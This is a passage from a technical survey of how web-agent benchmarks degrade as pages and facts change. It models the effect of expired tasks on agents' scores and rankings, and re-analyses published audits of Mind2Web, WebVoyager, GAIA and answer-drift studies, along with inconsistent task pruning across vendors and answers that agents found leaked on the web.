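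Wallace Koehler's sample of 361 random web addresses is a reason not to count on a permanent core of surviving pages. *Investigating the Change of Web Pages' Titles Over Time* recounts that the sample seemed to reach a "steady state" after losing about 67% of its addresses in four years. But only two addresses still worked after about 20 years, which is roughly what a constant half-life of 2.7 years would produce.

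A long-run average understates a benchmark's early loss. At the Pew loss of 22% of pages in two and a half years, only 47% of questions that rely on three facts would survive if each fact had one page, whereas the constant rate of 0.048 predicts 70%. If each fact had three independent pages, 97% would survive even at the Pew loss. Careful makers will avoid many of the fragile pages, so 47% is probably too pessimistic for them, but it may be about right for questions written from whatever a search happened to return.

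Mixed page lifetimes make a benchmark's loss rate fall over time, while substitute pages make it rise. It's impossible to know in advance which effect will be larger, so the first year's loss rate doesn't reliably predict the rate in later years.

### From valid tasks to scores

An agent's observed score depends on the share *v* of tasks that are still valid, the agent's accuracy *a* on those tasks, and the rate *b* at which the scoring rule gives it credit on invalid tasks.

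observed score = *va* + (1 − *v*)*b*

The rate *b* is rarely zero, because an agent may give an outdated answer that still matches the answer key, or a judge model may accept a plausible made-up answer to an impossible task.

Suppose a benchmark was fully valid at publication, and two years later *v* is 75% and *b* is 10% for every agent. Agents A and B haven't changed, and agent C is new.

| Agent | Accuracy on valid tasks | Score at publication | Score two years later |
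|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 80% | 62.5% |
| B | 70% | 70% | 55% |
| C | 85% | (not yet built) | 66.3% |

A is still ahead of B, but the gap has shrunk from 10 points to 7.5. Subtracting one agent's score from the other's cancels the *b* terms and leaves *v*(*a*₁ − *a*₂), so the gap is multiplied by *v* and the order stays the same. The random error from the limited number of tasks doesn't shrink in the same way, so agents with close scores become harder to tell apart.

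Comparing scores from different dates can be very misleading. C is the best of the three agents, but its 66.3% looks much worse than A's published 80%. An auditor who knows *v* and *b* can correct for this by solving the formula for *a*, but the result is sensitive to errors in those values. If the auditor thinks 85% of the tasks are valid when the true figure is 75%, they will calculate A's accuracy as about 72% instead of 80%.

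Invalid tasks also limit the highest score an agent can reach. In this example, even a perfect agent would score 77.5%. As scores approach this ceiling, invalid tasks account for a growing share of the failures. If 95% of a benchmark's tasks are valid and *b* is zero, an agent that gets 98% of the valid tasks right scores 93.1%, and nearly three-quarters of its failures come from invalid tasks. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) reports that faulty labels accounted for more than half of the models' failures on most of the ordinary language-model benchmarks it covers. People tended to blame all the remaining errors on the labels, which hid the models' real errors.

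Tasks that every agent fails are especially suspect. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, examined an image-recognition test set in which 11.1% of the labels were wrong. Among the images that all 66 classifiers got wrong, 61% were mislabeled. If web benchmarks behave similarly, refreshing one by keeping only the tasks that current agents fail will raise the share of expired tasks.

### When agents get unequal credit

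If *b* differs between two agents, the gap between their scores becomes

*v*(*a*₁ − *a*₂) + (1 − *v*)(*b*₁ − *b*₂)

and the weaker agent can come out ahead. Return to A and B, with 75% of the tasks valid. This time A always looks up the current facts and never gets credit for an expired answer, while B answers largely from memory and gets credit on 40% of the invalid tasks. A now scores 60% and B scores 62.5%. For the order to flip, B's *b* has to exceed A's by more than 30 points. If 90% of the tasks were valid, it would have to exceed it by 90 points, so a small loss of tasks can realistically reverse only agents that were already close.

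*BigO(Bench)* (2025) includes a test of this reasoning, although not on web tasks. In this benchmark, language models predict how a program's running time and memory use grow with its input. The benchmark's developers replaced some reference labels with wrong ones and rescored the same predictions. When they changed 15% of the running-time labels at random, the scores of all ten models fell by 13.7% to 14.3% of their original value, and none of the 45 pairs of models changed order. This is close to what the formula predicts when *b* is small and equal across models.

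Moving memory labels one step towards slower growth gave a different result. Llama 4 Scout gained 5% while the other eleven models lost up to 6.7%, and 9 of the 66 pairs of models swapped places. Almost 60% of Scout's original mistakes had been exactly one step too low, so many of them matched the altered labels and counted as correct. An agent that relies on old training data is in a similar position when a fact changes, because its typical mistake is the outdated answer, which is still in the key.

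Results from image classifiers suggest how large *b* can be in practice. Guo rescored the best model on part of ImageNet-Hard, a set of difficult images, accepting only labels for objects that people had found in the picture. The model's accuracy rose by one point, from 64.3% to 65.3%, and no model in the top ten moved by more than two places. But 26% of the best model's former errors now counted as correct and 13% of its former successes now counted as errors, so it had received undeserved credit under the original key on about 8% of the images. A small change in the total score after a repair is therefore weak evidence that the old answers were sound.

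Shared training data can make such credit unequal. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) reports that correcting the labels of mislabelled images drastically changed how 34 image models ranked on those images. One suggested explanation is that some models had learned the same errors in training. Correcting the labels did not change the rankings on the full test sets, as *BigO(Bench)* notes. This fits the formula, since most of the full set was valid and unequal credit on the rest had little weight.

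The comparison of A and B also assumes that both face the same *v*. This is reasonable for stale reference answers, which are the same for every agent, but less so for blocked or unreadable pages, which depend partly on the agent's browser. Testing both agents in the same week, with the same browser and kind of network connection, removes much of this difference, though the result then applies to A and B as run with that browser.

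Even for one agent, *a* may not stay fixed, because tasks don't expire at random. After two years at *r* = 0.048, 91% of questions that need one unsubstituted page survive, but only 62% of those that need five. If half the original questions are of each kind, and an agent answers 90% of the one-page questions and 50% of the five-page ones, its accuracy on the valid tasks rises from 70% to 74%, though the agent hasn't improved. The remaining questions are easier on average, which partly offsets the fall in the score from expired tasks.

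## Audits of tasks carried out on live websites

An auditor needs *v*, the share of tasks that are still valid, to correct an old benchmark's scores with the score formula. The direct way to find *v* is to check which tasks an agent could still complete. Researchers have done this mainly for Mind2Web and WebVoyager. The share of tasks they counted as lost ranges from under 1% to almost half, mostly because they counted different things.

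### Mind2Web after one year and after two

Mind2Web is a good starting point for measuring decay because each task has a recorded action sequence, its *reference trajectory*, which is evidence that the task was possible when it was recorded. Deng and colleagues also chose only sites that their recording tool could access without problems, and they discarded 61 of the 2,411 recorded tasks in a final check.

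The paper came out in June 2023 and doesn't give the recording dates, but its examples narrow them down. One task asks for a rental minivan from 5 to 8 April, and the saved page has 19 March 2023 preselected as the pick-up date. Booking sites usually preselect a day close to the current one, so this recording is probably from mid-March. Another task concerns a flight on 29 April 2023. Most of the tasks probably date from March to May 2023.

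A year later, in *WebCanvas*, Pan, Kong and colleagues (2024) turned part of the dataset into Mind2Web-Live, a benchmark for agents on the live web. They first excluded every task that mentioned a specific date or time. Of the 780 tasks they then selected, 96 no longer applied because the sites had changed. They dropped another 142 because the wording was ambiguous or because they couldn't define the steps an agent had to take to succeed, which left 542 tasks.

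In 2025, Xue and colleagues checked 650 randomly chosen tasks from the original Mind2Web dataset and found that 47% were invalid or had outdated reference trajectories. Their own benchmark, Online-Mind2Web, combines 167 of the original tasks with 24 rewritten ones, 34 from Mind2Web-Live and 75 new ones.

The table gives these results as yearly loss rates. It also includes a smaller check in which Pan and colleagues followed their 542 tasks for three months. Seven tasks expired, and the recorded trajectories of another 11 stopped matching the site.

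| Audit | What counts as lost | Share lost | Time elapsed | Loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mind2Web-Live, 2024 | task expired | 12% of 780 | about 1 year | 12% (8–18%) |
| Online-Mind2Web, 2025 | task invalid or trajectory outdated | 47% of 650 | about 1.9 years | 28% (24–36%) |
| Three-month check | task expired | 1.3% of 542 | 3 months | 5% (2–10%) |
| Three-month check | task expired or trajectory changed | 3.3% of 542 | 3 months | 13% (8–19%) |

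The ranges in brackets reflect 95% sampling error and, for the two large audits, uncertainty about the dates (0.8 to 1.25 years for the first and 1.6 to 2.1 years for the second). The bracketed ranges are probably too narrow, because they are calculated as if tasks broke independently, but one redesign can break every task on a site.

The two large audits probably do not belong on one curve. *WebForge* (Yuan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) cites them as showing that 12% of tasks expire within one year and nearly half become outdated within two. On a single curve, the yearly loss rate would jump from 12% in the first year to over 40% of the remaining tasks in the second. That would be surprising, since the loss rate should fall as the most fragile tasks disappear.

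More likely, the audits measured different things. Suppose the ferry company from the earlier example moves its booking form to another page. The recorded clicks no longer work, so the trajectory is outdated, but anyone can still book a crossing. The 2025 audit would include that task in its 47%, while the 2024 audit would count it as lost only if booking had become impossible. An outdated trajectory doesn't make a task invalid on the live web unless the scoring rule requires the agent to follow the old path.

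In the three-month check, counting changed trajectories as well as expired tasks raised the losses from 7 to 18, a factor of about 2.6. Scaling up the 2024 rate by the same factor predicts a loss of about 47% after 1.9 years. With counts this small, such an exact match is partly luck, but the difference in definition is clearly large enough to explain the gap.

The audits also differ in how they handled dated tasks. Pan and colleagues filtered them out and used all 179 tasks that remained in one of Mind2Web's test subsets. Deng and colleagues list 252 tasks in that subset, so the filter apparently removed about 29% of them. Xue and colleagues describe no such filter, and many dated tasks would have expired by 2025. If 29% of the tasks expired because of their dates and the rest at 12% a year, the total loss after 1.9 years would be about 45%. The two differences together would predict a loss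 of more than 47%, so the 2025 audit gives no reason to think that tasks became impossible faster in the second year.

The better estimate is therefore that about 12% of tasks that name no date become impossible each year. That is more than twice the rate at which deliberately selected pages disappear, 5% a year, even though Mind2Web's sites are among the most popular in their fields and unlikely to shut down. A task can become impossible without any page disappearing if the site drops a feature or a product.

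Neither large audit shows when a task failed. A task that broke a week after its recording looks the same as one that broke the day before the audit, so the yearly rates depend on assuming that losses were spread evenly. Measuring how losses were actually distributed over time would require repeated checks of the same tasks by the same rule. The three-month check comes closest to this. Its lower rate of 5% is consistent with the most fragile tasks having already failed, but seven expired tasks are too few to establish that.

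### WebVoyager and its many versions

According to Akkil and colleagues, WebVoyager's creators haven't maintained it, so each team that tests an agent has decided for itself what to do with expired tasks. Their survey of published results includes the following:

| Agent | Tasks removed from the 643 | CAPTCHAs and rate limits | Published success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilbur | none | counted as failures | 53% |
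| Agent-E | none | counted as failures | 73.2% |
| Convergence | 3 | unknown | 82% |
| Skyvern 2.0 | 8 | unknown | 85.8% |
| Operator | unknown number | unknown | 87% |
| Browser Use | 55 | unknown | 89% |
| Project Mariner, with tree search | unknown number | unknown | 90.5% |

Browser Use labelled its 55 tasks "impossible", but Akkil and colleagues found many of them merely difficult. Skyvern removed few tasks but rewrote many, making some easier. One task originally asked for a chocolate chip cookie recipe with a five-star rating, but Skyvern's version accepts 4.5 stars, which can save an agent several pages of search results. Akkil and colleagues work for Emergence AI, which makes Agent-E, so they are criticising competitors. They don't say how many tasks they considered possible, but readers can check the recipe example themselves.

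These choices could change the ranking of the agents. Browser Use passed 89% of 588 tasks, or about 523. Its score on the full benchmark would be 81% if it had failed all 55 of the tasks it left out, and 90% if it had passed them all. The same calculation gives Skyvern 85% to 86%, without adjusting for the easier wording. The published scores therefore cannot show which of the two did better on WebVoyager.

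The grading also differed. Browser Use had people recheck the runs that its automatic evaluator had marked as failures or unknown, but not those marked as successes, so the corrections could only raise the score.

Removing impossible tasks is reasonable if everyone removes the same ones, but Convergence, Skyvern and Browser Use removed 3, 8 and 55 tasks respectively. They published their results within a few months of each other, around the turn of 2025. The web can't have changed enough in that time to explain the difference, so the auditors must have disagreed about what makes a task impossible. None of the audits of Mind2Web or WebVoyager reports how often two people, working separately, agree that a task has expired. The uncertainty from such disagreements could easily be larger than the sampling error.

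More than 75 WebVoyager tasks contain fixed dates, which testers usually move into the future. The Agent-E team added eight months, while many other teams don't explain what they did. The choice of date affects difficulty because an agent may have to click through a calendar month by month to reach a distant date.

Akkil and colleagues' own version, Emergence WebVoyager, has 535 tasks and fixes many of these choices in advance:

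- A script fills in dates relative to the day of the test, such as a hotel stay that starts 20 days later.
- Each task names its website, and finding the answer elsewhere counts as a failure.
- Requests for a business that is "open now" specify a time of day instead.
- A person may solve a CAPTCHA if the task depends on that site.
- The tester may repeat a run after an outage, a rate limit or a CAPTCHA, but not after an error by the agent.

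Two researchers reviewed each task, and people grade the results using written criteria. Agreement between graders was 95.9%, but this mainly reflects how clearly people can judge an agent's success, not whether they would agree that an old task had expired.

On this version, OpenAI's Operator agent completed 68.6% of the tasks, compared with the 87% OpenAI had reported for WebVoyager. Its success rate ranged from 35% on Booking.com to 100% on Apple's site. The 18-point difference can't be attributed to outdated tasks, because Akkil and colleagues also replaced easy questions with harder ones, required the agent to use the named website and used human graders. Any of these changes could have lowered the score.

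### The same agent on 643 tasks and on 536

A fairer way to measure the effect of removing tasks is to score the same run with and without them. *Back to Basics* does this for an agent built on a small open model, Qwen3.5-4B. In October 2026, its team cut WebVoyager from 643 tasks to 536 for three reasons:

| Reason for removal | Tasks | Share of the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| On an existing list of impossible tasks | 48 | 7.5% |
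| On Cambridge Dictionary, which blocked the test network | 43 | 6.7% |
| Run with outdated wording | 16 | 2.5% |
| Total | 107 | 16.6% |

The list of 48 tasks came from earlier work on two other agents, Fara-7B and MolmoWeb. The 16 tasks with outdated wording were repairable. Fara-7B's developers had already updated the text, but *Back to Basics* had run its agents with the original 2023–24 wording. *Back to Basics* based every removal on the website or the wording, never on whether an agent had passed the task. It also moved the dates in 64 hotel and flight tasks forward by three years.

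The agent scored 60.3% on all 643 tasks and 69.2% on the remaining 536. The judge model had accepted its result on 17 of the 107 removed tasks, or 15.9%. In the score formula, *v* is therefore 0.834, *a* is 0.692 and *b* is 0.159:

0.834 × 0.692 + 0.166 × 0.159 = 0.603

The agreement is guaranteed because both scores come from the same results. But the calculation also gives a measured value for *b*, similar to the 10% assumed in the earlier example. Without credit for the removed tasks, the full score would have been 57.7%.

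Some of the 17 results may have been deserved. On Cambridge Dictionary, 93% of the 86 attempts in two full runs ended with the agent reporting a bot check, which leaves only six that could have succeeded. So unless the judge accepted answers that only reported the check, at least 11 of the 17 accepted results came from the 64 tasks that were on the impossible list or had outdated wording. Either the judge was too lenient or some of those tasks were still possible, as Akkil and colleagues had argued about Browser Use's list. Even if all 17 tasks were valid, this agent's accuracy on valid tasks would rise only from 69.2% to 70.2%.

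### Blocked sites and outdated tasks

The same figures roughly separate the two causes. Removing only the 64 tasks that were on the impossible list or had outdated wording would have raised the score from 60.3% to between 64% and 65%. Removing the 43 dictionary tasks accounts for the remaining four or five points. About half of the increase therefore came from removing tasks on a site that blocked this tester's network but might have worked for another tester.

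Those 64 tasks are the better basis for a loss rate. WebVoyager's tasks date from around the turn of 2024, and Fara-7B was published by late 2025. Losing 10% of the tasks in about 1.9 years comes to between 5% and 6% a year. This estimate depends on the quality of the list. It leaves out tasks that expired in 2026 and tasks with fixed dates, which expire on known days instead of at a yearly rate.

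Blocking is harder to express as a rate. WebVoyager and Online-Mind2Web both left out sites with CAPTCHAs or strong bot protection, yet by October 2026 *Back to Basics* found about 6.7% of the tasks in each benchmark on blocked sites. Some of those sites had probably become stricter in the meantime, but *Back to Basics* also used a different network from the one used to build each benchmark. The network can affect an agent's results. Pan and colleagues ran an agent based on GPT-3.5 on the same 104 tasks from three countries, with the same operating system and browser, and it completed 17% of them from the United States, 21% from Singapore and 9% from the United Kingdom. Blocking may not be the only reason for these differences, since sites also change their layout by country or show visitors in Europe a cookie notice first.

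*Back to Basics* set aside an Online-Mind2Web site as blocked if at least half of the attempts on it, over two full runs, ended with the agent reporting a bot check or a refusal. CAPTCHAs at a login or sign-up step didn't count. Nine sites, covering 20 tasks in total, met this rule, including Google Shopping, Target and Kaggle. On drugs.com, which accounted for eight of the 20 tasks, only 9 of 16 attempts ended at a check. On the sites that remained, 5 of 560 attempts did.

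Removing these tasks hardly changed the result. The same agent scored 25.7% on all 300 tasks and 26.1% on the remaining 280, which implies that it got credit for 4 of the 20 removed tasks. Rearranging the score formula shows why the effect was so much smaller than for WebVoyager:

increase in score = (1 − *v*)(*a* − *b*)

| | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks removed, 1 − *v* | 16.6% | 6.7% |
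| Accuracy on the remaining tasks, *a* | 69.2% | 26.1% |
| Credit on the removed tasks, *b* | 15.9% | 20% |
| Increase in score (points) | 8.9 | 0.4 |

The team removed a smaller share of the tasks, and the agent did only slightly better on the remaining tasks than on the removed ones. An agent that fails most valid tasks gains little when invalid ones are removed. With WebVoyager's values for *v* and *b*, an agent with 90% accuracy on valid tasks would gain about 12 points, while one with 30% would gain about two. Comparing a recent agent's score on a reduced set with an older agent's score on the full set therefore exaggerates progress, especially when the recent agent is strong.

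The small change on Online-Mind2Web also doesn't mean that its tasks had stayed valid. Nobody had published a list of impossible tasks for that benchmark, so *Back to Basics* removed only tasks on blocked sites. Any tasks that had expired for other reasons were still among the 280 and could lower the agent's score.

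## Audits of questions answered from the web

Redesigning a page usually does less harm to these questions than to tasks on a named website, because the agent can usually look for the answer elsewhere. The main dangers are that the evidence disappears or that the answer changes. Most question writers guard against both by choosing answers that they expect to stay the same. This seems to work fairly well. GAIA has probably lost between 2% and 4% of its questions a year, although that estimate rests on one person's audit and some guesswork. Questions that involve changing facts or require a particular site can expire much faster.

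### Choosing answers that will last

GAIA, BrowseComp and AssistantBench (a set of time-consuming web research questions) are all designed to have answers that won't change. In GAIA, 355 of the 466 questions require web browsing. Mialon and colleagues based these on trusted pages that seemed unlikely to disappear soon, and often named the page in the question. Their examples are Wikipedia, the preprint server arXiv, and Papers With Code, a site that linked machine-learning papers to their code and results. Other GAIA questions come with a file that contains the evidence, or are puzzles that need no source.

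A question could specify a version of a page that was likely to change. One GAIA question relies on the US federal standards for butterfat in ice cream "as reported by Wikipedia in 2020". Unlike most sites, Wikipedia keeps the old versions of its articles, so an agent can still open the 2020 text.

Mialon and colleagues also checked each site's robots.txt, a file in which the owner can ask programs to stay away from some or all pages. This reduced the risk of blocking at the time, but owners can change the file later.

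The GAIA paper found the benchmark robust to changes in practice, but still suggested removing broken questions and adding new ones each year. Meta has since shut down one of the paper's three example sources, Papers With Code. It closed in July 2025, according to CodeSOTA's *Papers with Code · Shutdown record*, less than two years after the GAIA paper came out. The old address now redirects to a list of trending papers on Hugging Face, a website where researchers share models and datasets, as Coursera's *papers with code* explains. Archived copies of the data survive up to July 2025, so an agent that found one could still answer a question about an old result.

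### An audit of GAIA

In July 2026, the Hugging Face user anivenu audited the 165 questions in GAIA's validation set, the part with public answers, and judged 27 of them, or 16.4%, defective (*GAIA-Verified*, 2026). The corrected version leaves out 18 of these questions and changes the reference answers of the other 9. It doesn't reword any questions or alter the scoring program.

The audit describes four causes, and only the first is decay.

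| Cause | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Source drifted or died | The answer was right when written, but the web has since changed |
| Wording | A literal reading of the question leads to a different answer |
| Annotator error | The answer was wrong from the start |
| Format | The answer breaks GAIA's own rules for how to write answers |

The first group includes databases whose owners have recalculated their figures or filled in missing records. Such changes can alter the answer even to a question about a past date. For example, the number of shipwrecks a database lists for 1950 rises if a volunteer adds a wreck from that year that the database had missed. Other sources in this group lost the page or site feature that the question depended on.

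GAIA's formatting rules exclude articles such as "the", but two of the reference answers include one. The scoring program doesn't ignore articles, so an agent that follows the rules fails both questions.

The dataset's description doesn't count the defects by cause. It says only that outdated sources and poor wording account for most of them, and plain annotator errors for a minority. It calls the nine answers that anivenu corrected "simply wrong", which suggests that most of those were original errors. The outdated questions are then probably among the 18 that were beyond repair, along with the badly worded ones. The table shows what different splits by cause would imply, assuming that about 2.8 years passed between the writing of the questions and the audit.

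| Assumption | Expired questions | Share of the 165 | Loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the removed questions expired | 9 | 5.5% | 2% |
| All of the removed questions expired | 18 | 10.9% | 4% |
| All of the defective questions expired | 27 | 16.4% | 6% |

The rate in the last row is too high because at least the two format errors had nothing to do with decay. But about a quarter of GAIA's questions need no browsing and can hardly expire, so the first two rates would be about a third higher, or roughly 3% to 5% a year, if they covered only questions that need the web. That is still no faster than the rate at which deliberately selected pages disappear, and well below the 12% a year for undated Mind2Web tasks.

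Nobody else seems to have published a check of these verdicts. A check would be easy, because the audit's evidence is in a public repository and the corrected dataset lists each of the nine new answers beside the original. Before the audit, users had started at least four threads on GAIA's Hugging Face discussion page about specific questions whose answers they thought were wrong.

A defect rate of 16% would not be unusual even for a new benchmark whose answers have not had time to decay. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026), Wang, Bianchi and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.7 to look for faults in 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The model read the task files without running any tasks. It reported major faults in 25.7% of all tasks and in 17.1% of the 2,210 tasks that involve retrieving information. Some of these reports must be false alarms. In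 a test on a benchmark of command-line tasks, a slightly older model could also read records of agents' runs, and 58% of the faults it reported clearly matched repairs that the benchmark's maintainers had made independently. The maintainers had missed some real faults, so more than 58% of the reports were correct.

### Scores that are too high for the audit

If none of the 27 defective questions gives credit for a correct answer, an agent that answers everything correctly scores 83.6%. The highest accuracy on Princeton's *GAIA Benchmark* leaderboard, which uses the same 165 questions, is 79.2%. The top agent's accuracy on the 138 sound questions could be anywhere from 75% to 95%, depending on how many of the defective ones it got credit for.

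However, one result is hard to reconcile with the audit. In *FINEVERIFY*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested agents on the GAIA questions that require searching but no images or files. Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, got 89% of them right in a single attempt, and two methods of choosing among four attempts raised this to 96.9%. The published percentages imply 64 questions, so the best result was 62 out of 64. At GAIA's overall defect rate, about 10 of the 64 should have been defective, so the agent would have received credit for at least 8 of those.

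There are several possible explanations:

- This group of questions may have fewer defects than the rest, although leaving out questions that come with their own evidence should make decay more common.
- Zhao and colleagues used a judge model, which would probably accept an answer without its article. This could explain at most two questions.
- Some badly worded questions may still lead most readers to the intended answer, in which case the audit was stricter than it needed to be.
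- The agent may have found leaked answers.

Agents may find leaked answers when they search the web. In the Hugging Face thread *Agents search for answers and find them in this repository*, eengad describes a research assistant that found the answer to a GAIA question in GAIA's own public repository. According to another Hugging Face thread, Bing had indexed some of the validation answers. An agent that finds a leaked answer can be marked correct even if that answer has expired, so a high score doesn't prove that the questions are still valid. Records of the pages the agent visited would help show whether it found leaked answers.

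### Questions tied to one website

WebRetriever, a benchmark from July 2026, gives the agent less freedom. It has 1,550 tasks on 800 live websites. In its hardest version, the agent starts from a given page and must find the answer on that site, without a search engine or any other source. This restriction sets *m*, the number of pages that state each fact in the earlier formula for question survival, close to one. Many of the sites are statistical portals, rankings and dashboards, which their owners update regularly.

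*WebFovea* reports an agent's results on 100 public tasks from this version. The agent went through many revisions, and the failure analysis uses its best result on each task.

| Result | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Answered correctly | about 55 |
| Reference answer outdated or defined differently | 13 |
| Site unreachable from the tester's network | 16 |
| Agent could not operate the page, or the task required something the rules or tools did not allow | about 10 |
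| Agent took a wrong path or made a wrong decision | 3 |

The categories are approximate, and some tasks fall into more than one. If the 13 and the 16 don't overlap, an agent on that network could pass at most 71 tasks, and the 55 correct answers are 77% of those. Only a few of the failures would then come from the agent's poor decisions.

Thirteen mismatches are a lot for a benchmark that had been public for only about two months when the agent's official tests ended in early September 2026. But they can't give a loss rate, because the benchmark's makers may have recorded the answers well before publication, and some of the 13 may never have matched the site. *WebFovea* recommends storing a timestamped screenshot with each reference answer to settle such cases.

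The 16 unreachable sites are even less suitable for estimating decay, because other testers may have been able to open them. On that network, though, they caused a larger loss than the outdated answers did.

### Errors where the pages cannot change

BrowseComp-Plus replaces the live web with a stored collection of pages, so it can be used to measure original errors separately. Zhao and colleagues found 10 errors in a random sample of 200 of its questions.

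Their method first splits a question into conditions. A question about a person might require that she was born in a certain decade, studied at a certain university and later won a certain prize. The agent proposes an answer, and a second process searches for evidence on each condition and labels it as supported, contradicted or not found. They found two kinds of error. Some reference answers lacked support for at least one condition, and some questions had more than one answer that met all the conditions.

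Neither kind is a sign of decay, because the stored pages have not changed since the benchmark came out. An unsupported condition might mean that the collection lacks the right page, but that would also be a fault in the original benchmark. The estimated error rate is 5%, with a 95% range of about 3% to 9%. The true rate may be higher, because the method finds a second correct answer only if an agent proposes it.

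These errors are about as common as two years of decay at GAIA's estimated rate.

### How quickly facts change

Choosing unchanging answers excludes much of what people want to know. FreshQA, a question set that its makers update regularly, includes changing facts and sorts its questions by how quickly the answer changes. Apart from questions with a false premise, it has three groups:

| Group | How often the answer changes | Example from the Norrey Islands |
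|---|---|---|
| Never-changing | Almost never | Who designed the tallest lighthouse? |
| Slow-changing | Over several years | How many lighthouses can visitors climb? |
| Fast-changing | Within a year or less | What does a return ferry crossing cost? |

In the survival formula, the group affects only *F*, the chance that a fact hasn't changed. Even an answer that never changes is lost if the only page that states it disappears.

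Jiang and colleagues measured how many answers had become outdated in five older datasets. A language model picked out the *time-sensitive* questions, which have a checkable answer that can change. A search pipeline then looked up the current answers on 18 and 19 July 2025. The *Dataset Drift Score* is the share of time-sensitive questions whose reference answer differs from the one the pipeline found.

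Two of the published scores can't be right. One is the 63.8% for BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. The same paper reports that GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, gave the current answer to 77.8% of BoolQ's time-sensitive questions, including 17.1% where the reference answer was different. The reference answer was therefore still current for the other 60.7%, so at most 39.3% can be outdated. Similar arithmetic gives a minimum of 30%.

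The published score of 24.2% for Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, is too low, because the results for GPT-4o mini imply that at least 35% of the answers had changed. Both incorrect scores equal another model's accuracy on the same questions, which suggests a copying error. The table uses the corrected ranges for these two datasets and the published scores for the others.

| Dataset | Released | Time-sensitive questions | Outdated share of those | Outdated share of all questions |
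|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | July 2017 | 2.2% of 11,313 | 37% | 0.8% |
| BoolQ | May 2019 | 13.8% of 3,270 | 30–39% | 4–5% |
| Natural Questions | July 2019 | 10.2% of 7,830 | at least 35% | at least 3.6% |
| TruthfulQA | May 2022 | 19.6% of 817 | 37% | 7.2% |
| SelfAware | July 2023 | 11.2% of 2,475 | 28% | 3.2% |

The last column is the most useful for judging a whole benchmark. TriviaQA lost less than 1% of its answers in eight years because it contains few questions about changing facts. TruthfulQA lost over 7% in about three years, or a little over 2% a year. These losses come only from changed facts. Link rot would add to them for an agent that has to find the evidence.

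The corrected figures show no clear trend between a dataset's age and how outdated it is. Jiang and colleagues conclude that older datasets are more outdated, but they relied on the incorrect score for BoolQ. The lack of a clear trend may be partly because SelfAware took some of its questions from older datasets, including TriviaQA, so those questions are older than its release date suggests.

### When the current answer is marked wrong

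The other two measures in *When Benchmarks Age* concern the effect on scores. The *Evaluation Misleading Rate* is the share of time-sensitive questions on which a model gives the current answer and fails because the reference answer is different. The *Temporal Alignment Gap* compares two accuracies:

gap = share of answers that match the current facts − share that match the reference answers

A positive gap means that the model knows the current facts better than its score suggests.

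Jiang and colleagues tested eight language models released between July 2023 and September 2024. None of them could search the web. GPT-4o mini's results on the 160 time-sensitive questions in TruthfulQA show how the measures work.

| GPT-4o mini's answer matched | Questions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Both the current and the reference answer | 45 | Pass |
| Only the current answer | 37 | Fail |
| Only the reference answer | 12 | Pass |
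| Neither | 66 | Fail |

The model answered 82 of the 160 questions correctly according to current facts but received credit for only 57. Its Evaluation Misleading Rate is 23%, because 37 of its correct answers were marked wrong. Another 12 answers were outdated but received credit, which reduces the gap between the two scores to 25 questions, or about 16 percentage points.

These two kinds of error can cancel out completely. On TriviaQA, Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, had a gap of zero even though it failed 28 questions for giving the current answer and passed another 28 by giving the outdated one. A gap near zero therefore doesn't mean that the reference answers are correct.

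Across all models and datasets, the misleading rate ranged from 8% to 24%, and the gap was positive in 70% of cases. The rate cannot exceed the Dataset Drift Score, because a current answer is marked wrong only when the reference answer is outdated. An agent that always found the current answer would fail every outdated question and so reach that limit. Web agents should therefore lose more points to outdated reference answers than these models did.

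The results also include a real example of unequal credit. About 59 of the 160 TruthfulQA questions had outdated answers. GPT-4o mini got credit for 12 of those (20%) and Llama 3 8B for 25 (42%). The two models look almost equal when judged by the reference answers, with 57 and 52 passes, but GPT-4o mini matched the current answers about twice as often, 82 times to 40. The effect on the full benchmark is much smaller, because four-fifths of TruthfulQA's questions aren't time-sensitive.

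Outdated evidence can also lead a model to give the old answer. BoolQ comes with a passage for each question, and Jiang and colleagues tested the models with and without it. GPT-4o mini's gap was +4 points when it saw only the question and −15 points when it also saw the passage. Six of the other seven models moved in the same direction. BoolQ tests reading comprehension, so a model is right to answer from the passage. But an agent that opens an outdated page on the live web may be misled in the same way.

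### Using search to decide what is true

All these results depend on the pipeline's answers being correct and current. The pipeline first searched Wikipedia, which supplied the answer to 22% of the questions. It split each remaining question into parts and searched Google up to 15 times, until a language model rated the evidence sufficient.

Three experts checked 105 of the results and judged 89.5% of them accurate. Their agreement was only moderate, at 0.58, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Wrong results can make a correct reference answer look outdated. If 10.5% of the pipeline's answers are wrong and each creates a false mismatch, correcting for these errors would lower SelfAware's drift score from 28% to about 20%.

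The selection of questions adds a smaller error. In a check of 150 questions, the model picked out all the time-sensitive ones, but about a sixth of its picks weren't time-sensitive. If the reference answer to a question that isn't time-sensitive differs from the pipeline's answer, either the reference answer was wrong from the start or the search result was bad, because the fact can't have changed.

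Other errors hide real changes. The language model had instructions to accept evidence that gave a reasonable answer, even if it wasn't the most recent, and the only age-related reason for rejection in those instructions was information more than a decade out of date. The experts were asked to judge whether a result was factually accurate, but not to look for a newer one. So if the pipeline found an old page that agreed with the reference answer, the question could count as unchanged even if the correct answer had since changed.

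A search pipeline is especially risky for scoring web agents because it can make the same mistakes they do. Suppose an eighth lighthouse has opened, but the pipeline and an agent both find the old travel guide that gives seven. Both match the reference answer, so the question looks sound. To catch the error, a person would have to check the heritage trust's own page and record the date, even for questions where the pipeline found no mismatch.

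## Experiments in which only the web or the date changes

Audits can't always separate decay from original errors or from disagreements between auditors. An experiment that holds the agent's side of the test fixed avoids much of this uncertainty.

Suppose an agent reports that visitors can climb seven lighthouses in the Norrey Islands and cites the heritage trust's page. If a judge model accepts that sentence today and rejects it a month later, the agent can't be the cause, because its sentence is the same. The only likely causes are a change on the web, inconsistent judging, and temporary network faults, and repeated tests can measure the last two. Errors present from the start affect both results equally, so they mostly cancel out in the comparison.

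Researchers have run such experiments on agents' finished work, on single requests to online tools, and on tasks at websites where only the design changed.

### The same results judged a month later

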